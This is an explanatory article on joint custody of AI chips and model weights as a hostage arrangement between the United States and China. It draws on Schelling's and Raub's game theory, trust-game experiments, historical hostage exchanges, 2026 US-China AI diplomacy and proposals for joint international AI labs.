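# Joint custody of AI compute and models as a mutual hostage arrangement between rival states

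## What is joint custody of AI, and what problem between rival states is it meant to solve?

Joint custody of AI is an arrangement in which two or more states together hold AI chips, data centres or trained models, so that none of them can use or remove them alone. In the simplest version, the United States and China would jointly pay for one data centre. Engineers from both countries would work there, and the machines would begin a large computation only after an official from each government had approved it. If either government refused to let the other train a new model, the chips would sit idle. A government could still send soldiers into the building or build a second data centre in secret, and much of the debate over joint custody is about those two possibilities.

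No data centre is under this kind of joint custody. Proponents of the idea expect AI to matter so much that the two leading powers will want some leverage over each other's programmes. The idea has precedents. Rulers once handed over sons to guarantee treaties, and during the Cold War some nuclear weapons in Europe could be used only with the consent of both Washington and the ally whose forces would have fired them.

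### Chips, weights and training runs

A modern AI model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called weights, so anyone who copies the weights has the model. Training starts with roughly random weights and adjusts them repeatedly until the model gives good answers. This takes compute, meaning specialised chips and the computing work they do. A frontier training run, the large computation that produces one of the most capable models of its time, uses tens of thousands of chips or more for weeks or months, in buildings that draw as much electricity as a town.

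Chips and model weights pose different custody problems. Chips are bulky, expensive and hard to replace. Guards can count them, an army can seize or destroy them, and if one state takes them, the other no longer has them. Weights fit on a few storage drives, and a thief can copy them without removing the original, perhaps without anyone noticing. Joint custody of weights is therefore closer to keeping a shared secret than to sharing a safe with two locks. Stolen weights still need chips to run on, though, so a state that has put most of its compute under joint control can do less with a stolen model than one that has kept its own data centres.

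### Why a promise of restraint is worth little

A decisive lead is an AI advantage large enough that rivals can no longer resist or punish the state that holds it. Nobody knows whether such a lead is possible. It might come through much faster weapons research or through cyberattacks that paralyse an opponent's forces. Against a nuclear-armed rival, it would also have to include some way of blunting the nuclear weapons, which would be hard. But a government can fear such a lead without being certain of any of this. If it thinks its rival may gain one in two years, those years may be the last in which its own threats are effective, so sabotaging or bombing the rival's data centres looks better now than it will later.

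Both sides would normally prefer a deal to fighting, but they may not get one, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose two states contend over something worth 100 to each. If they fight today, the laggard has a 40% chance of winning all of it, and each side loses 15 whoever wins. The laggard can therefore expect 25 from fighting (40 less 15) and the leader 45. Both would do better with a peaceful split that gives the laggard 35 and the leader 65. Once the leader has its decisive lead, however, the laggard's chance of winning drops to, say, 5%, and it can expect a net loss of 10 from fighting. The leader can then take the whole 100, and the laggard will accept this because fighting would leave it worse off.

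The laggard must now choose between fighting, which is worth 25 to it, and accepting a promise of 35 that the leader will later have no material reason to keep. If a broken promise would leave the laggard with nothing, it should accept only if it thinks the leader is more than 71% likely to keep the promise (25 divided by 35). Few governments would trust a rival that much.

The leader also loses from this, since it would get 65 from the deal and only 45 from the fight. It would bind itself to the deal if it could. This is the commitment problem, in which two parties would both gain from a deal but cannot trust each other to keep it. Private firms in this position sign a contract and rely on a court, but no court can compel a great power. States mostly rely on the prospect of future dealings, since a government that cheats on a trade agreement this year will find it harder to get one next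 year. That doesn't work when one state has a decisive lead, because it no longer needs anybody's cooperation. The laggard's promises are hard to trust too, because it can agree to hold back in return and then run a covert project, a secret AI effort outside the agreed facilities.

This argument assumes that a strike would work. If bombing a data centre sets the rival back six months and brings retaliation, the laggard gains very little. The argument also assumes that the laggard believes it is losing. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official whose remarks were reported by the US government broadcaster Voice of America (VOA), says the United States has an advantage in AI but China remains close enough to think it can catch up. If he is right, Beijing has less reason to strike first than the numbers above imply. It also has less reason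 to accept restraints, because a state that expects to win does not want the race stopped. Finally, each government has to judge its rival's progress accurately, or it may attack over a lead that does not exist or fail to notice a real one.

### What the two states could share, and how it would help

Proposals for joint custody differ in what the states would share. They could run a single organisation with a common budget and staff, and own its models jointly. They could keep their chips at one site, possibly in a third country, while each continues to train its own models there. Or they could share control of the chips through a two-key rule, enforced by people or machinery, under which an action needs the consent of both parties. The chips could then stay at home in Nevada and Guizhou, but neither government could start a large training run without the other's approval.

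Each of these can exist without the others. Scientists from two countries could run a common project and each take a copy of the weights home, in which case neither side would hold anything the other needs. Two national programmes could rent halls in the same building without sharing any code. The closest form combines a joint project, a common site and two-key control, and it requires the most from governments that do not trust each other.

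Joint custody can make a promise more believable by giving each side something to lose if it cheats. A hostage is something valuable to the party that gives it, held where the other party can take or destroy it if a promise is broken. A bond is a hostage in the form of money or property. In the earlier invented example, a leader that breaks its promise ends up with 100 instead of 65, a gain of 35. If the leader has chips within the laggard's reach, losing them would reduce that gain.

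Joint custody can also reduce what each side gains from cheating, even if nobody can punish the cheater. A state that keeps nine tenths of its chips at a shared site and leaves the agreement has only the remaining tenth to work with until it buys more. It may never reach the decisive lead that made cheating attractive. This works only if the other state can stop it from taking the chips or switching them back on under its own control.

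Third, each side can see more of what the other is doing. Engineers who work in the same hall would probably notice an unapproved training run sooner than a spy agency looking at satellite pictures. Earlier warning gives the other side time to respond while a response can still make a difference, and the added visibility reassures a government that would otherwise have assumed the worst.

Joint custody is hard to design mostly because these benefits conflict. A joint project lets each side see a great deal, but it also teaches each side what the other knows, so a state that leaves may be a stronger competitor than when it joined. Valuable chips make a site a good hostage, but they also make it worth stealing. The host state might expropriate the site even if the other party has kept every promise. A site in either rival's own country is therefore lopsided, because the host controls the guest's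 chips while the guest holds nothing of the host's. Moving the site to a third country removes that imbalance but makes both rivals depend on the third country's good behaviour.

A covert project weakens joint custody. Engineers at the shared site learn nothing about a data centre hidden inside a mountain, and if that data centre is large enough, the state that owns it may be willing to lose its chips at the shared site.

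### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The two governments are a long way from any of these arrangements. So far they have agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other when something goes badly wrong. They held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, during their regular trade consultations, according to the Chinese Commerce Ministry (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Later that month, after Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the White House announced a standing "Super Intelligence Dialogue" ("super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI) and a channel for incidents. The next exchange was due by November. The White House fact sheet does not define an incident (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026), and it was unclear what kind of notice each side would give the other (Berkowitz, *U.S.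 and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

An incident channel offers only a little of one of the three benefits. It lets each government see somewhat more of the other's troubles, but only what the other chooses to report, and it puts nothing at stake. Even this requires rules and procedures that both countries may still lack. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group told VOA that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring their big AI companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on a threshold for telling the other side. His example of a likely trigger was an autonomous AI agent breaking into websites or other internet resources in either country.

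Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote after the September summit that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", a remark Stan quotes. That position would presumably rule out a data centre that needed Beijing's approval to run. Experts who spoke to VOA before the November round did not expect technological cooperation to come up, and McGuire thought September's modest results might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow.

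Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary and Washington's lead in the dialogue, was more hopeful, within limits. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said in a speech on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. Six days later, the US Commerce Department tightened the rules on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese entities rent computing power. Renting this computing power is a commercial arrangement, not joint custody, but it is one of the few ways Chinese developers use advanced American chips in third countries, and Washington was closing it off. China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling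 for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans must always be involved when AI is used in major military decisions (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This is the most concrete result of the autumn's diplomacy on AI, but no written statement released after the talks contains it, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reports that neither side has explained how it would work. The Chinese summary of the meeting promised greater cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough.

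The two governments set a date for the exchange due by November. According to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, both sides confirmed a second session for the 27th, evidently of November, with preparations running through the trade consultations. The delegations may have met quietly that day, but no public account of the session seems to have appeared by early December, so it would be unwise to credit it with any result.

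Contacts between the two militaries have meanwhile grown. Defence officials held talks on crisis communication in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and a working group on unsafe encounters at sea met in Shanghai later that month, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). Elbridge Colby, the undersecretary of defence for policy, said on 1 December that "we are not pursuing the strangulation of China", and that Washington would insist on a favourable balance of power in the Indo-Pacific. He may well mean it, but Washington has put up nothing as security for this promise of restraint, and a later administration, or the same one with a larger lead, could drop it without losing anything. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where the unfinished business from Shenzhen is mostly tariffs.

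## How does handing over a hostage or a bond make a promise credible?

If Washington had left something valuable in Chinese hands, officials in Beijing would have had a reason to believe Colby's assurance, whatever they thought of his sincerity. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Schelling (1980) pointed out that this remedy is old. The ancients exchanged hostages, drank wine from the same glass to show it wasn't poisoned, and met in public places where neither side could easily massacre the other. Schelling thought modern governments might badly need equivalents, including some they would find distasteful.

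Giving a rival power over oneself can make a promise credible, because the rival can then punish a breach. Textbooks list the right to be sued among a corporation's legal privileges. The right is useful because a company that nobody could sue would struggle to borrow money, since lenders couldn't enforce its promise to repay. Schelling also describes a kidnapper who would like to release his prisoner. The prisoner is willing to promise not to inform on him, and the kidnapper would like to believe it, but once free the prisoner would have every reason to talk. Schelling suggests that the prisoner confess to a crime, or commit one in front of the kidnapper, so that the kidnapper can blackmail him into silence.

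He also applied this to a state about to pull far ahead. A nation close to an irresistible surprise-attack weapon, he wrote, may want to forswear it so that its enemy doesn't strike in desperation while it still has a chance. He added "if there is any possible way to do so", and finding a way is difficult.

Rulers who exchanged hostages took care over the order of the steps. *The System of Hostage Regulations in Rome and the Greco-Roman World* describes an alliance that Perseus of Macedon made with Genthius of Illyria in 168 BC, during Perseus's war with Rome. Genthius swore his oath and sent his hostages first. Perseus then swore his own oath, accepted the Illyrian hostages and sent Macedonian ones in return. Only after that did he release the money he had promised, which would have been the hardest thing to recover.

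In *Contract Law and the State of Nature* (1985), the legal scholar Anthony Kronman asked how people can make agreements when no state exists to enforce them. Besides hostages, he considered collateral, tying one's own hands, and what he called union, in which the parties merge their interests so far that cheating is no longer attractive. A joint AI laboratory with common ownership would be an attempt at union. Chips that a rival can seize are closer to a hostage or to collateral, and the difference between those two is important.

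### What the giver must stand to lose

Raub's *Commitments by Hostage Posting* (2009), which builds on earlier work with Jeroen Weesie, presents the basic condition as a game. One player decides whether to rely on another. If she doesn't, each gets a modest payoff, P. If she does, the other player can honour her trust, which gives each of them a larger payoff, R, or abuse it, which gives him a still larger payoff, T, and leaves her worse off than if she had stayed out. She can see that T is larger than R, so she stays out, and both get only P.

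Suppose the second player hands over something worth H to him before the first player decides, and he loses it if he abuses her trust. Abuse now brings him T − H, while honesty still brings him R, so he will be honest if H is larger than T − R. The first player can work this out too, so she relies on him. He gets the hostage back at the end and is better off by R − P, so a selfish player would offer one voluntarily.

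Raub's cheat always loses his hostage. A government with a covert project might not. Suppose the holder catches and punishes cheating with probability q. The cheat then loses qH on average, so cheating brings T − qH, and honesty pays as long as

H ≥ (T − R) / q.

In the earlier invented example, two rivals contend over something worth 100, and fighting would bring the leader 45 and the laggard 25. Suppose they have settled on a slightly different split, with 60 for the leader and 40 for the laggard. A leader that cheats and gets away with it takes the whole 100, a gain of 40. If the laggard has an even chance of catching and punishing it, the leader must have at least 80 at stake (40 divided by 0.5) to deter it from cheating. With only 70 at stake, cheating would bring it 65 on average (100 less half of 70), more than the 60 it gets by keeping the agreement.

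The size of the hostage needed depends heavily on q, the chance of punishment. If punishment were certain, a hostage worth 40 would be enough. At a one in four chance the leader must stake 160, and at one in ten it must stake 400, four times the value of what the two states are fighting over. No government could post that much without pledging assets from outside the contest. Improving detection may therefore do more for an agreement than enlarging the hostage, and it is probably cheaper.

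Detection is also only part of q, because the holder must discover the breach, be sure enough of it to act, and then act. If the chance of discovery is 70% and the chance that the holder then follows through is also 70%, q is about 49%, roughly the even chance in the example. Spies and inspectors can raise the chance of discovery, but the chance of follow-through depends on the holder's nerve.

The formula treats a government as indifferent between a certain 60 and a gamble that averages 60. A cautious government would need less at stake to keep its promise. One that thinks its survival depends on winning might gamble even when the average payoff is lower than the certain one.

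Many promises concern things that nobody can see. Schelling advises tying the bargain to something observable, even if it isn't what the parties care about. An employer who cannot watch every employee may agree to treat a specified loss of stock as proof of theft. Two governments cannot observe an intention to train a forbidden model, but they could agree that a certain level of unexplained electricity use at a declared site counts as a breach. Such a rule makes punishment more likely, but it will also punish some honest parties, as when a faulty meter or a heatwave pushes the reading over the limit.

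Raub shows that this possibility sets an upper limit on the hostage, because a sensible party will refuse to put up something too valuable if it could lose it without anyone cheating. His model is more elaborate, but the numbers above show the effect. Let e be the chance that an honest leader loses its hostage through error, accident or a false accusation. Honesty is then worth 60 − eH and cheating 100 − qH, so the hostage must be worth at least 40 / (q − e) to deter cheating. Fighting brings the leader 45, so it will refuse any hostage worth more than 15 / e.

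With q still at 0.5 and a 5% chance of wrongful loss, any hostage worth between 89 and 300 will work. If that chance rises to 10%, the range narrows to 100 to 150. At 15%, the leader would have to post at least 114 but would refuse to post more than 100, so no hostage can support the deal. Two governments that distrust each other enough to need hostages may well put the chance of wrongful loss above 15%.

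Schelling suggests dividing the deal into small pieces to reduce this problem. If two people each promise a million dollars to the Red Cross on condition that the other gives too, whoever pays first risks being cheated. If they pay in small alternating instalments, neither risks more than one instalment at a time, and each has a reason to continue. Two states could likewise move chips to a shared site in monthly batches. If cheating in any one month gained the leader only 5, a hostage worth 10 would be enough at the same even odds. This works only if the gain from cheating also comes in small amounts, but a decisive lead might arrive all at once.

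### A hostage that the holder would not want to keep

The party holding a hostage may be tempted to keep it even when the giver behaves. The economist David Friedman illustrates this problem in *The Hostage Problem* with a sale of rice. A buyer agrees to take a hundred bushels in a month's time at ten dollars each. The seller worries that the buyer will find cheaper rice and refuse delivery, so he asks for a deposit. But then the seller is tempted to keep the deposit and sell the rice to somebody else. If the seller pays a deposit to the buyer instead, the buyer has the same temptation. Friedman's solution is for the buyer to leave his eldest son with the seller until he has paid, because the son is precious to the buyer but the seller gains nothing by keeping him.

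Kronman distinguishes hostages from collateral. Both parties value collateral, as they do money, but a hostage in his narrower sense is worth much to the giver and little or nothing to the holder. *Credible Commitments* (Williamson 1983) gives the example of a king who must send one of his two daughters to an enemy as a pledge. He loves them equally, so sending either would be equally painful to him. He should send the plainer one, because her captor will be less tempted to keep her.

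Williamson, writing about firms, observed that credible commitments appear mainly alongside irreversible, specialised investments. One example is a factory that a supplier builds to one customer's design. The supplier loses heavily if the relationship ends, but the customer would have little use for the building if it took possession.

In the earlier example, the laggard gets 40 from the deal and 25 from fighting. If it seizes the leader's hostage and then fights, it gets 25 plus whatever the hostage is worth to it, including any help in the fight itself. It will be tempted to do this if the hostage is worth more than 15 to it. But the hostage must be worth at least 80 to the leader to deter the leader from cheating. The leader therefore has to find a hostage that it values more than five times as highly as the laggard does.

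Raub calls reciprocal posting the obvious remedy when both sides can cheat. If the laggard has also handed something over, it will be more reluctant to seize what it holds. This works much better when the hostages are sons than when they are goods that both sides can use. Suppose each state keeps chips worth 80 on the other's soil, and the chips are equally useful to both. If the laggard seizes the leader's chips, the leader seizes the laggard's, and the laggard has gained nothing. But a leader that breaks the agreement can also make up its loss by seizing the laggard's chips. After a mutual seizure each state has as many chips as before, all of them now at home, so the posted chips don't secure the promise.

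Using a third party as the holder removes some of this temptation, but the third party can be paid to cancel the commitment, as Schelling shows with an example about a house. A buyer would pay up to $20,000 but wants the seller to believe that he won't go above $16,000, so he makes an enforceable bet with a third person that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more. The seller can then point out to the third person that the bet will pay nothing if the house sells for $16,000, and offer him a modest sum to release the buyer. All three might then prefer to cancel the bet. A third country that held chips for Washington and Beijing would be open to similar offers from either, with larger sums and probably some threats.

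### Chips and weights as hostages

Advanced AI chips fit Kronman's description of collateral far better than his description of a hostage, because whoever takes them can run them. When two states are racing, a seizure also shifts the balance in two ways, since the holder gains the computing power that the giver loses. The chip rules that Washington tightened in November rest on the view that advanced chips are valuable in Chinese hands, whereas a princess in Williamson's sense must not be valuable to her captor. The United States would therefore take a large risk by placing a big stock of chips within China's reach as security for its own good behaviour.

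Designers can try to make the chips less valuable to a captor. If a chip stopped working unless its owner regularly renewed a permission, a captor could deprive the owner of it without being able to use it, and the seized chip would be worth little more than its parts. How far this lowers the chip's value to the captor depends on how long the lock would survive an attack by a government with good engineers and physical possession of the hardware. A lock that lasts a few months may be enough if the chips would be badly out of date by the time anyone broke it, but not if the captor expects the contest to last for years.

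Pledged chips also lose value as better ones appear every year or two. Suppose a hostage worth 80 at the start loses 30% of its value in a year. It is then worth 56, and with a 50% chance of punishment it deters only gains of up to 28, while the leader could gain 40 by breaking the agreement. Meanwhile, the leader may be getting closer to a lead worth having. The parties would need to top up the pledge regularly, and either could refuse each time.

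Model weights make even worse hostages, though they are arguably the most valuable thing either side owns. A hostage has to be something the holder can give back, and returning the drives means nothing if the holder keeps a copy. The owner then loses only the advantage of being the only one with the model, and the holder gains about as much. Threatening to end the deal does little to deter copying, because the copying may go unnoticed. Encrypting the weights so that the holder could delete but not read them would prevent the theft, but the owner would keep a backup at home and lose nothing when the holder deleted them.

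The remaining candidates for a hostage are things that are valuable to one side and useless to the other, and AI programmes contain some of them. A data centre built into a state's own power grid, with its own software and staff, is worth a great deal to that state while it runs. A rival that could switch it off or wreck it would gain nothing from doing so except the owner's loss. The state can therefore offer the data centre as a hostage without moving it, by giving the rival the ability to damage it. Some Cold War thinking treated cities as hostages in the same way.

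### Compensating the victim and revealing the giver

Raub distinguishes three functions of a hostage: deterring the giver from breaking a promise, compensating the injured party, and signalling what kind of party the giver is. In his example, an employer pays to train a new employee and fears that he will leave for a better offer. The employee can sign a contract to repay part of the cost if he quits early, or he can buy a house near the office. Both make leaving more expensive, but only the contract gives the employer any money back. Buying the house signals that he doesn't expect an offer from a distant city, since the purchase would be foolish if he did.

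Compensation matters most when things often go wrong for reasons other than cheating. In Raub's model, a party who faces a high risk of this kind won't go ahead unless the hostage covers some of her losses, but a party who faces a low risk will. This conflicts with the advice to pledge the plain princess, whom the holder won't want to keep, because a hostage can compensate its holder only if the holder values it. If rival states pledge usable chips, the victim of a breach is better protected but has more reason to fabricate one. Pledging chips that lock removes that temptation but leaves the victim of a real breach with hardware it can't use.

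Compensation also has to arrive while the victim can still use it. Taking over a rival's chips would help a state that is six months behind and has some hope of catching up, but it would do little for one whose rival had already gained a decisive lead.

A pledge signals trustworthiness only if a trustworthy giver loses less by making it than an untrustworthy one. If both lose equally little, both will make it, and the other side learns nothing. A government with no covert project gives up little by moving its chips to a shared site, apart from some convenience and some secrecy about its methods. A government planning a covert project needs those chips elsewhere and would lose more, so a government's willingness to make the pledge is reassuring.

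This reasoning reverses if a state has a large hidden stock of chips, because it can give up the declared ones more easily than an honest state that has no others. A generous offer might then come from the government the other side should worry about. A pledge of chips is informative only to someone who knows roughly how many the giver has in total. Without a trustworthy count, the other side can't tell whether a pledge of 100,000 chips is nine tenths of a programme, which would suggest good faith, or a third of one, which would suggest the opposite.

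### What players did in the laboratory

Economists and psychologists have tested these ideas with people playing for small sums. Bracht and Feltovich (2007), in *Efficiency in the trust game*, used a very simple trust game. An investor has two units of money and decides whether to hand them to another player, the allocator. If she does, the money quadruples to eight, and the allocator either splits it equally or keeps it all. A selfish allocator keeps it, so a selfish investor who foresees this never invests, and the pair ends up with two units instead of eight.

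The experimenters then let the allocator place some money in escrow before the investor's decision. He lost it if he kept the proceeds and got it back otherwise. Forfeited money went to no one, so this hostage could deter the allocator but not compensate the investor. Keeping everything gained him four, so an amount above four should have kept him honest and an amount below four should have made no difference. In some games the allocator could choose an amount above four, and in others he could choose only a smaller one. In two further versions they imposed the amount on him, and a control group played without escrow.

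As the theory predicts, investors generally invested when the allocator had put up the large escrow, and allocators generally split the proceeds. Allocators who could choose whether to put it up nearly always did, since they also came out ahead. It made little difference whether allocators volunteered the escrow or the experimenters required it, but the result for required escrow is of little help to two governments because a treaty cannot force them to put it up.

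Without a large escrow, trust began at a similar level and then declined. Allocators increasingly kept the money, investors increasingly refused to invest, and in some cases investment fell to zero by the end. Small deposits brought somewhat more investment than no deposit, but allocators who had made them became no more honest than the others as the rounds went on. A token bond may therefore sustain an agreement for only a few rounds. If two states posted something symbolic and then saw a year of compliance, they would not have learned much about whether it would continue.

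A small deposit can also mislead investors. In the early rounds, they trusted an allocator more after a small deposit if it was the largest he could have made, as though it showed goodwill. These allocators were no more likely to split the money, and investors eventually learned to stop rewarding the gesture. Bracht and Feltovich also tested whether a small financial penalty would drive out people's natural willingness to cooperate, and found only limited evidence that it did.

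Even an adequate incentive doesn't make everyone cooperate. Bracht and Feltovich describe a 1999 experiment by Andreoni and Varian in which people played 15 rounds of an uneven prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. In another 25 rounds, each player could first offer to pay the other for cooperating. When the offers were large enough to make cooperation the selfish choice, people still cooperated only about 70% of the time. Nobody seems to know quite why. If governments were no more consistent than these players, an agreement with large enough incentives would still fail nearly a third of the time.

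Keren and Raub (1993), in *Resolving social conflicts through hostage posting*, ran several experiments on hostages in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma. Raub, reviewing this and similar work, concludes that hostages which compensate the other player have a strong effect on trust and cooperation. This seems to conflict with the advice to give the enemy something he doesn't want. The rules of the games probably explain the difference. In Raub's basic model the giver loses the hostage only if he abuses trust, and in Bracht and Feltovich's experiment the allocator could count on getting his money back if he split the proceeds. In neither case could the holder keep the hostage when the giver cooperated, and without that risk players have good reason to favor valuable hostages.

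Laboratory holders also have no armies, and their punishments are automatic, so q is effectively 1. The experiments show that people understand a bond and respond sensibly to its size, but they are weak evidence about how a holder under threat would decide whether to use it.

### When the giver cares less than the holder thinks

Friedman tells how King Stephen had to decide whether to kill a hostage during his twelfth-century war with Matilda over the English crown. John Marshall, a minor baron, held Newbury Castle for Matilda, and Stephen had attacked it without success. John offered to surrender if no relief came within three days. Stephen agreed on condition that John hand over his second son, William, as a hostage, and then withdrew his army. John used the time to bring in supplies and hire troops. When Stephen came back and threatened to kill the boy, John replied that he still had William's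 brother, and the hammer and anvil with which to forge more sons. Stephen couldn't bring himself to kill William, who grew up to be one of the most powerful barons in England and governed the country as regent for a child king.

Friedman reads this as a king overestimating what the hostage was worth to his father. Stephen may have thought that H was above the threshold when it was well below. But the bargain would have failed anyway if John was sure that Stephen would never kill the boy, because he would then have put q near zero, and even a beloved son would not have been enough. It is hard to tell whether John was relying on his own indifference to the boy or on Stephen's mercy. His remark about the hammer and anvil doesn't settle it, since a father who adored his son would also want Stephen to think that killing him was pointless. The story comes from a biography that appeared shortly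 after William's death, and the remark may have been embellished.

Schelling regarded this uncertainty as the main drawback of hostages between rational enemies, because neither side can see what the other values. A king who sends his daughter to an enemy's court, he wrote, may be unable to calm the enemy's fear that he really dislikes the girl. Chips are easier to value because they have a market price, but the formula uses what the loss would mean to a government when it is deciding whether to cheat. A government that has quietly built a replacement cares very little about the chips it has pledged.

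Any hostage holder who can choose whether to carry out the threat faces Stephen's problem. Once John had broken his word, killing William would not have opened the castle gates. Friedman suggests that Stephen might have done better in the war if he had been the sort of man who carries out a threat even when it no longer serves any purpose. A laggard holding the leader's chips would be in a similar position after a breach. Destroying them would not undo the breach and might bring retaliation from a rival that had just become stronger. If the chips shut down automatically unless both parties renewed the permission, the laggard would not need the courage to act after a breach, because it could simply withhold its renewal.

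A hostage can also fail because the side that gave it wants to break the promise more than it wants the hostage back, even if the holder's resolve is clear to everyone. Friedman begins with a Norse myth in which the gods want to tie up the wolf Fenrir, who distrusts them and insists that the god Tyr put his right hand in the wolf's mouth as security. The gods value the hand and Fenrir is willing to bite it off, but they want him tied up more, so they leave him bound and Tyr loses the hand. A state that expected cheating to give it a decisive lead might likewise sacrifice a hall of chips.

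### Exchanging people

Schelling imagined a scheme, which he did not recommend, in which every American five-year-old went to kindergarten in Russia, in schools Americans had built for the purpose, and each new class arrived before the old one left. He wrote that there would then seem to be no chance that the United States would start a nuclear war against Russia. The scheme satisfies Williamson's condition almost perfectly, because the parents would value nothing more and the Soviet government would have had no use for the children. But it runs into the difficulty that Stephen faced. Schelling doubted that the Russians would be quite sure that the children would restrain Washington, and he thought it nearly impossible for the Soviet government to persuade Americans that it would be bound by fear for its own children.

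His other suggestions included exchanging populations between nations that hate each other, and moving both countries' governing agencies to one island, where they would occupy alternate blocks of a city. He also noticed that governments already had similar arrangements they had not planned. American divisions in Europe served partly to show that the United States could not stay out of a European war, and he thought the soldiers' wives and children had perhaps shown this more convincingly than the soldiers. He added that the presence of tourists might deter an invasion during the peak season.

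The anthropologist J. Kenneth Smail (2016), in *The Giving of Hostages*, took the idea more seriously as policy. From 1982 onwards he had published proposals for the superpowers to exchange hostages, and by 1988 he was writing about volunteers. He calls such people "emissaries of trust" and wants to recover an older meaning of "hostage", someone given rather than seized. Volunteers make the scheme far less repellent than Schelling's kindergartens, but they may also make it weaker, because a government ready to risk nuclear war has already accepted the deaths of many people who did not volunteer. Neither superpower took up the proposal.

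An AI site staffed by both countries would contain some accidental hostages of this sort. American engineers working at one in China would be within reach of the Chinese government, and Washington would presumably consider their safety before bombing the site. Unlike Schelling's five-year-olds, though, they would also be useful to the host, because they know how the United States builds its models.

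Schelling thought the superpowers had already exchanged hostages without moving anybody, because each left its cities undefended against the other's weapons. He called this balance of terror, if stable, "a massive and modern version" of the old practice. The holder isn't tempted to keep the hostage, as it might be with a princess, because destroying a city doesn't give the holder possession of it. The arrangement also needs no neutral guardian. But Schelling said the balance holds only if neither side could use a surprise attack to destroy the other's ability to strike back, and a state with a decisive lead might be able to do that.

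## Which joint AI projects have been proposed, and who would control them?

A hostage arrangement threatens to punish a state that exploits its lead in AI. Several writers would rather prevent the lead by having governments build the most capable AI together. People often call this a "CERN for AI", after the physics laboratory near Geneva where European states pooled their money for particle accelerators too expensive for national budgets. Some proposals under this name would put American and Chinese researchers in the same laboratory, while others would leave out China, or both China and the United States.

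### Projects that both rivals could join

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed a strict early version of a joint AI project in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do almost any intellectual work people do. One facility would have the sole right to develop advanced AI, and member states would ban training runs above a set size everywhere else. Cloud-computing companies, which already track the size of their customers' computing jobs, would enforce the ban. The facility would be in a neutral, secure place, cut off from the internet, and its scientists would face prison for disclosing its secrets.

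Hausenloy and colleagues propose a consortium that the United States and China might champion, along with a first group of supporters. Any country could join the ban and share the benefits, beginning with scientific discoveries such as new medicines, but only vetted experts would do the most advanced research. If the experts could not show that a new system was safe, they would stop and wait for better methods. The plan somewhat resembles the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 for international control of atomic energy, which the Soviet Union rejected. Hausenloy and colleagues do not discuss whether governments would accept the consortium, and they give no voting rule.

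*The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) proposes merging a leading American lab with a leading Chinese one, such as OpenAI with DeepSeek. Both governments would put their AI funding into the new lab, which would hire the best researchers from each country and buy more chips than anyone else. It would train one base model and adapt it into American and Chinese versions, each suited to its country's politics and values. The two countries would also split inference compute, the computing power used to run trained models, about equally, because a model is of little use to a country that can run only one copy for every 10,000 its rival runs.

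Goldstein and Salib, a philosopher and a law professor, propose a shared lab rather than a shared ban because they think AI differs from nuclear weapons. A state that gives up missiles can spend the money on hospitals, but giving up frontier AI would also mean giving up the medicine and economic growth they expect from it, so they call AI disarmament a "nonstarter". They don't say where the lab would be, how the two governments would settle disagreements or what would happen if one of them left.

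### Why a shared model could replace a hostage

Goldstein and Salib's plan aims to reduce what a state could gain by cheating, whereas a hostage deters cheating by adding to the penalty. Neither government would have to put up a hostage. The leading state can give its rival a copy of its model and keep the original. If both have the best model, neither has a decisive lead, and racing ahead brings no advantage.

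The proposal calls for a lab that is visibly the best in the world. As long as it is, each government knows that its access puts it at the frontier. A promise to share models wouldn't be enough, because either country could keep its best model and hand over an inferior one.

A government that secretly built a better model would regain its lead, and it could start from the joint lab's methods and perhaps its model. Goldstein and Salib rely on the lab's size to prevent this, since a small covert project would struggle to compete with the largest stock of chips in the world. But an equal split of inference compute would leave each country with a large stock of its own, and many of the chips that run models can also train them. A state could use those chips for a secret training run without building anything satellites would notice. The lab would therefore still need inspectors or some control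 over the chips each country holds. If neither worked well, the two governments would again need a hostage arrangement.

The country that is ahead also needs a reason to accept equal shares. In the earlier invented example, fighting over a prize of 100 would bring the leader 45 and the laggard 25, so both would do better with half each. But a leader that is sure of winning an undisturbed race expects 100 if the laggard doesn't attack and 45 if it does, so it should prefer half only if it thinks the chance of an attack is above about 91%. A leader that gives itself an even chance of winning, and would get nothing if it lost, would do at least as well with half even if it feared no attack.

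American interest in a joint lab would thus depend heavily on how confident Washington was of winning the AI race. Goldstein and Salib had argued for collaboration over racing in an earlier essay, *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (2025). They wrote it after DeepSeek released a model that matched OpenAI's o1, when an American victory looked less certain than it had a few months before.

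### Projects for allies, investors and middle powers

Most later designs keep the rival out of the laboratory. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a project modelled on Intelsat, the international consortium that built a global network of communications satellites and gave countries votes roughly in proportion to their investment. The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are important to the chip supply chain. All would agree to stop frontier training outside the project.

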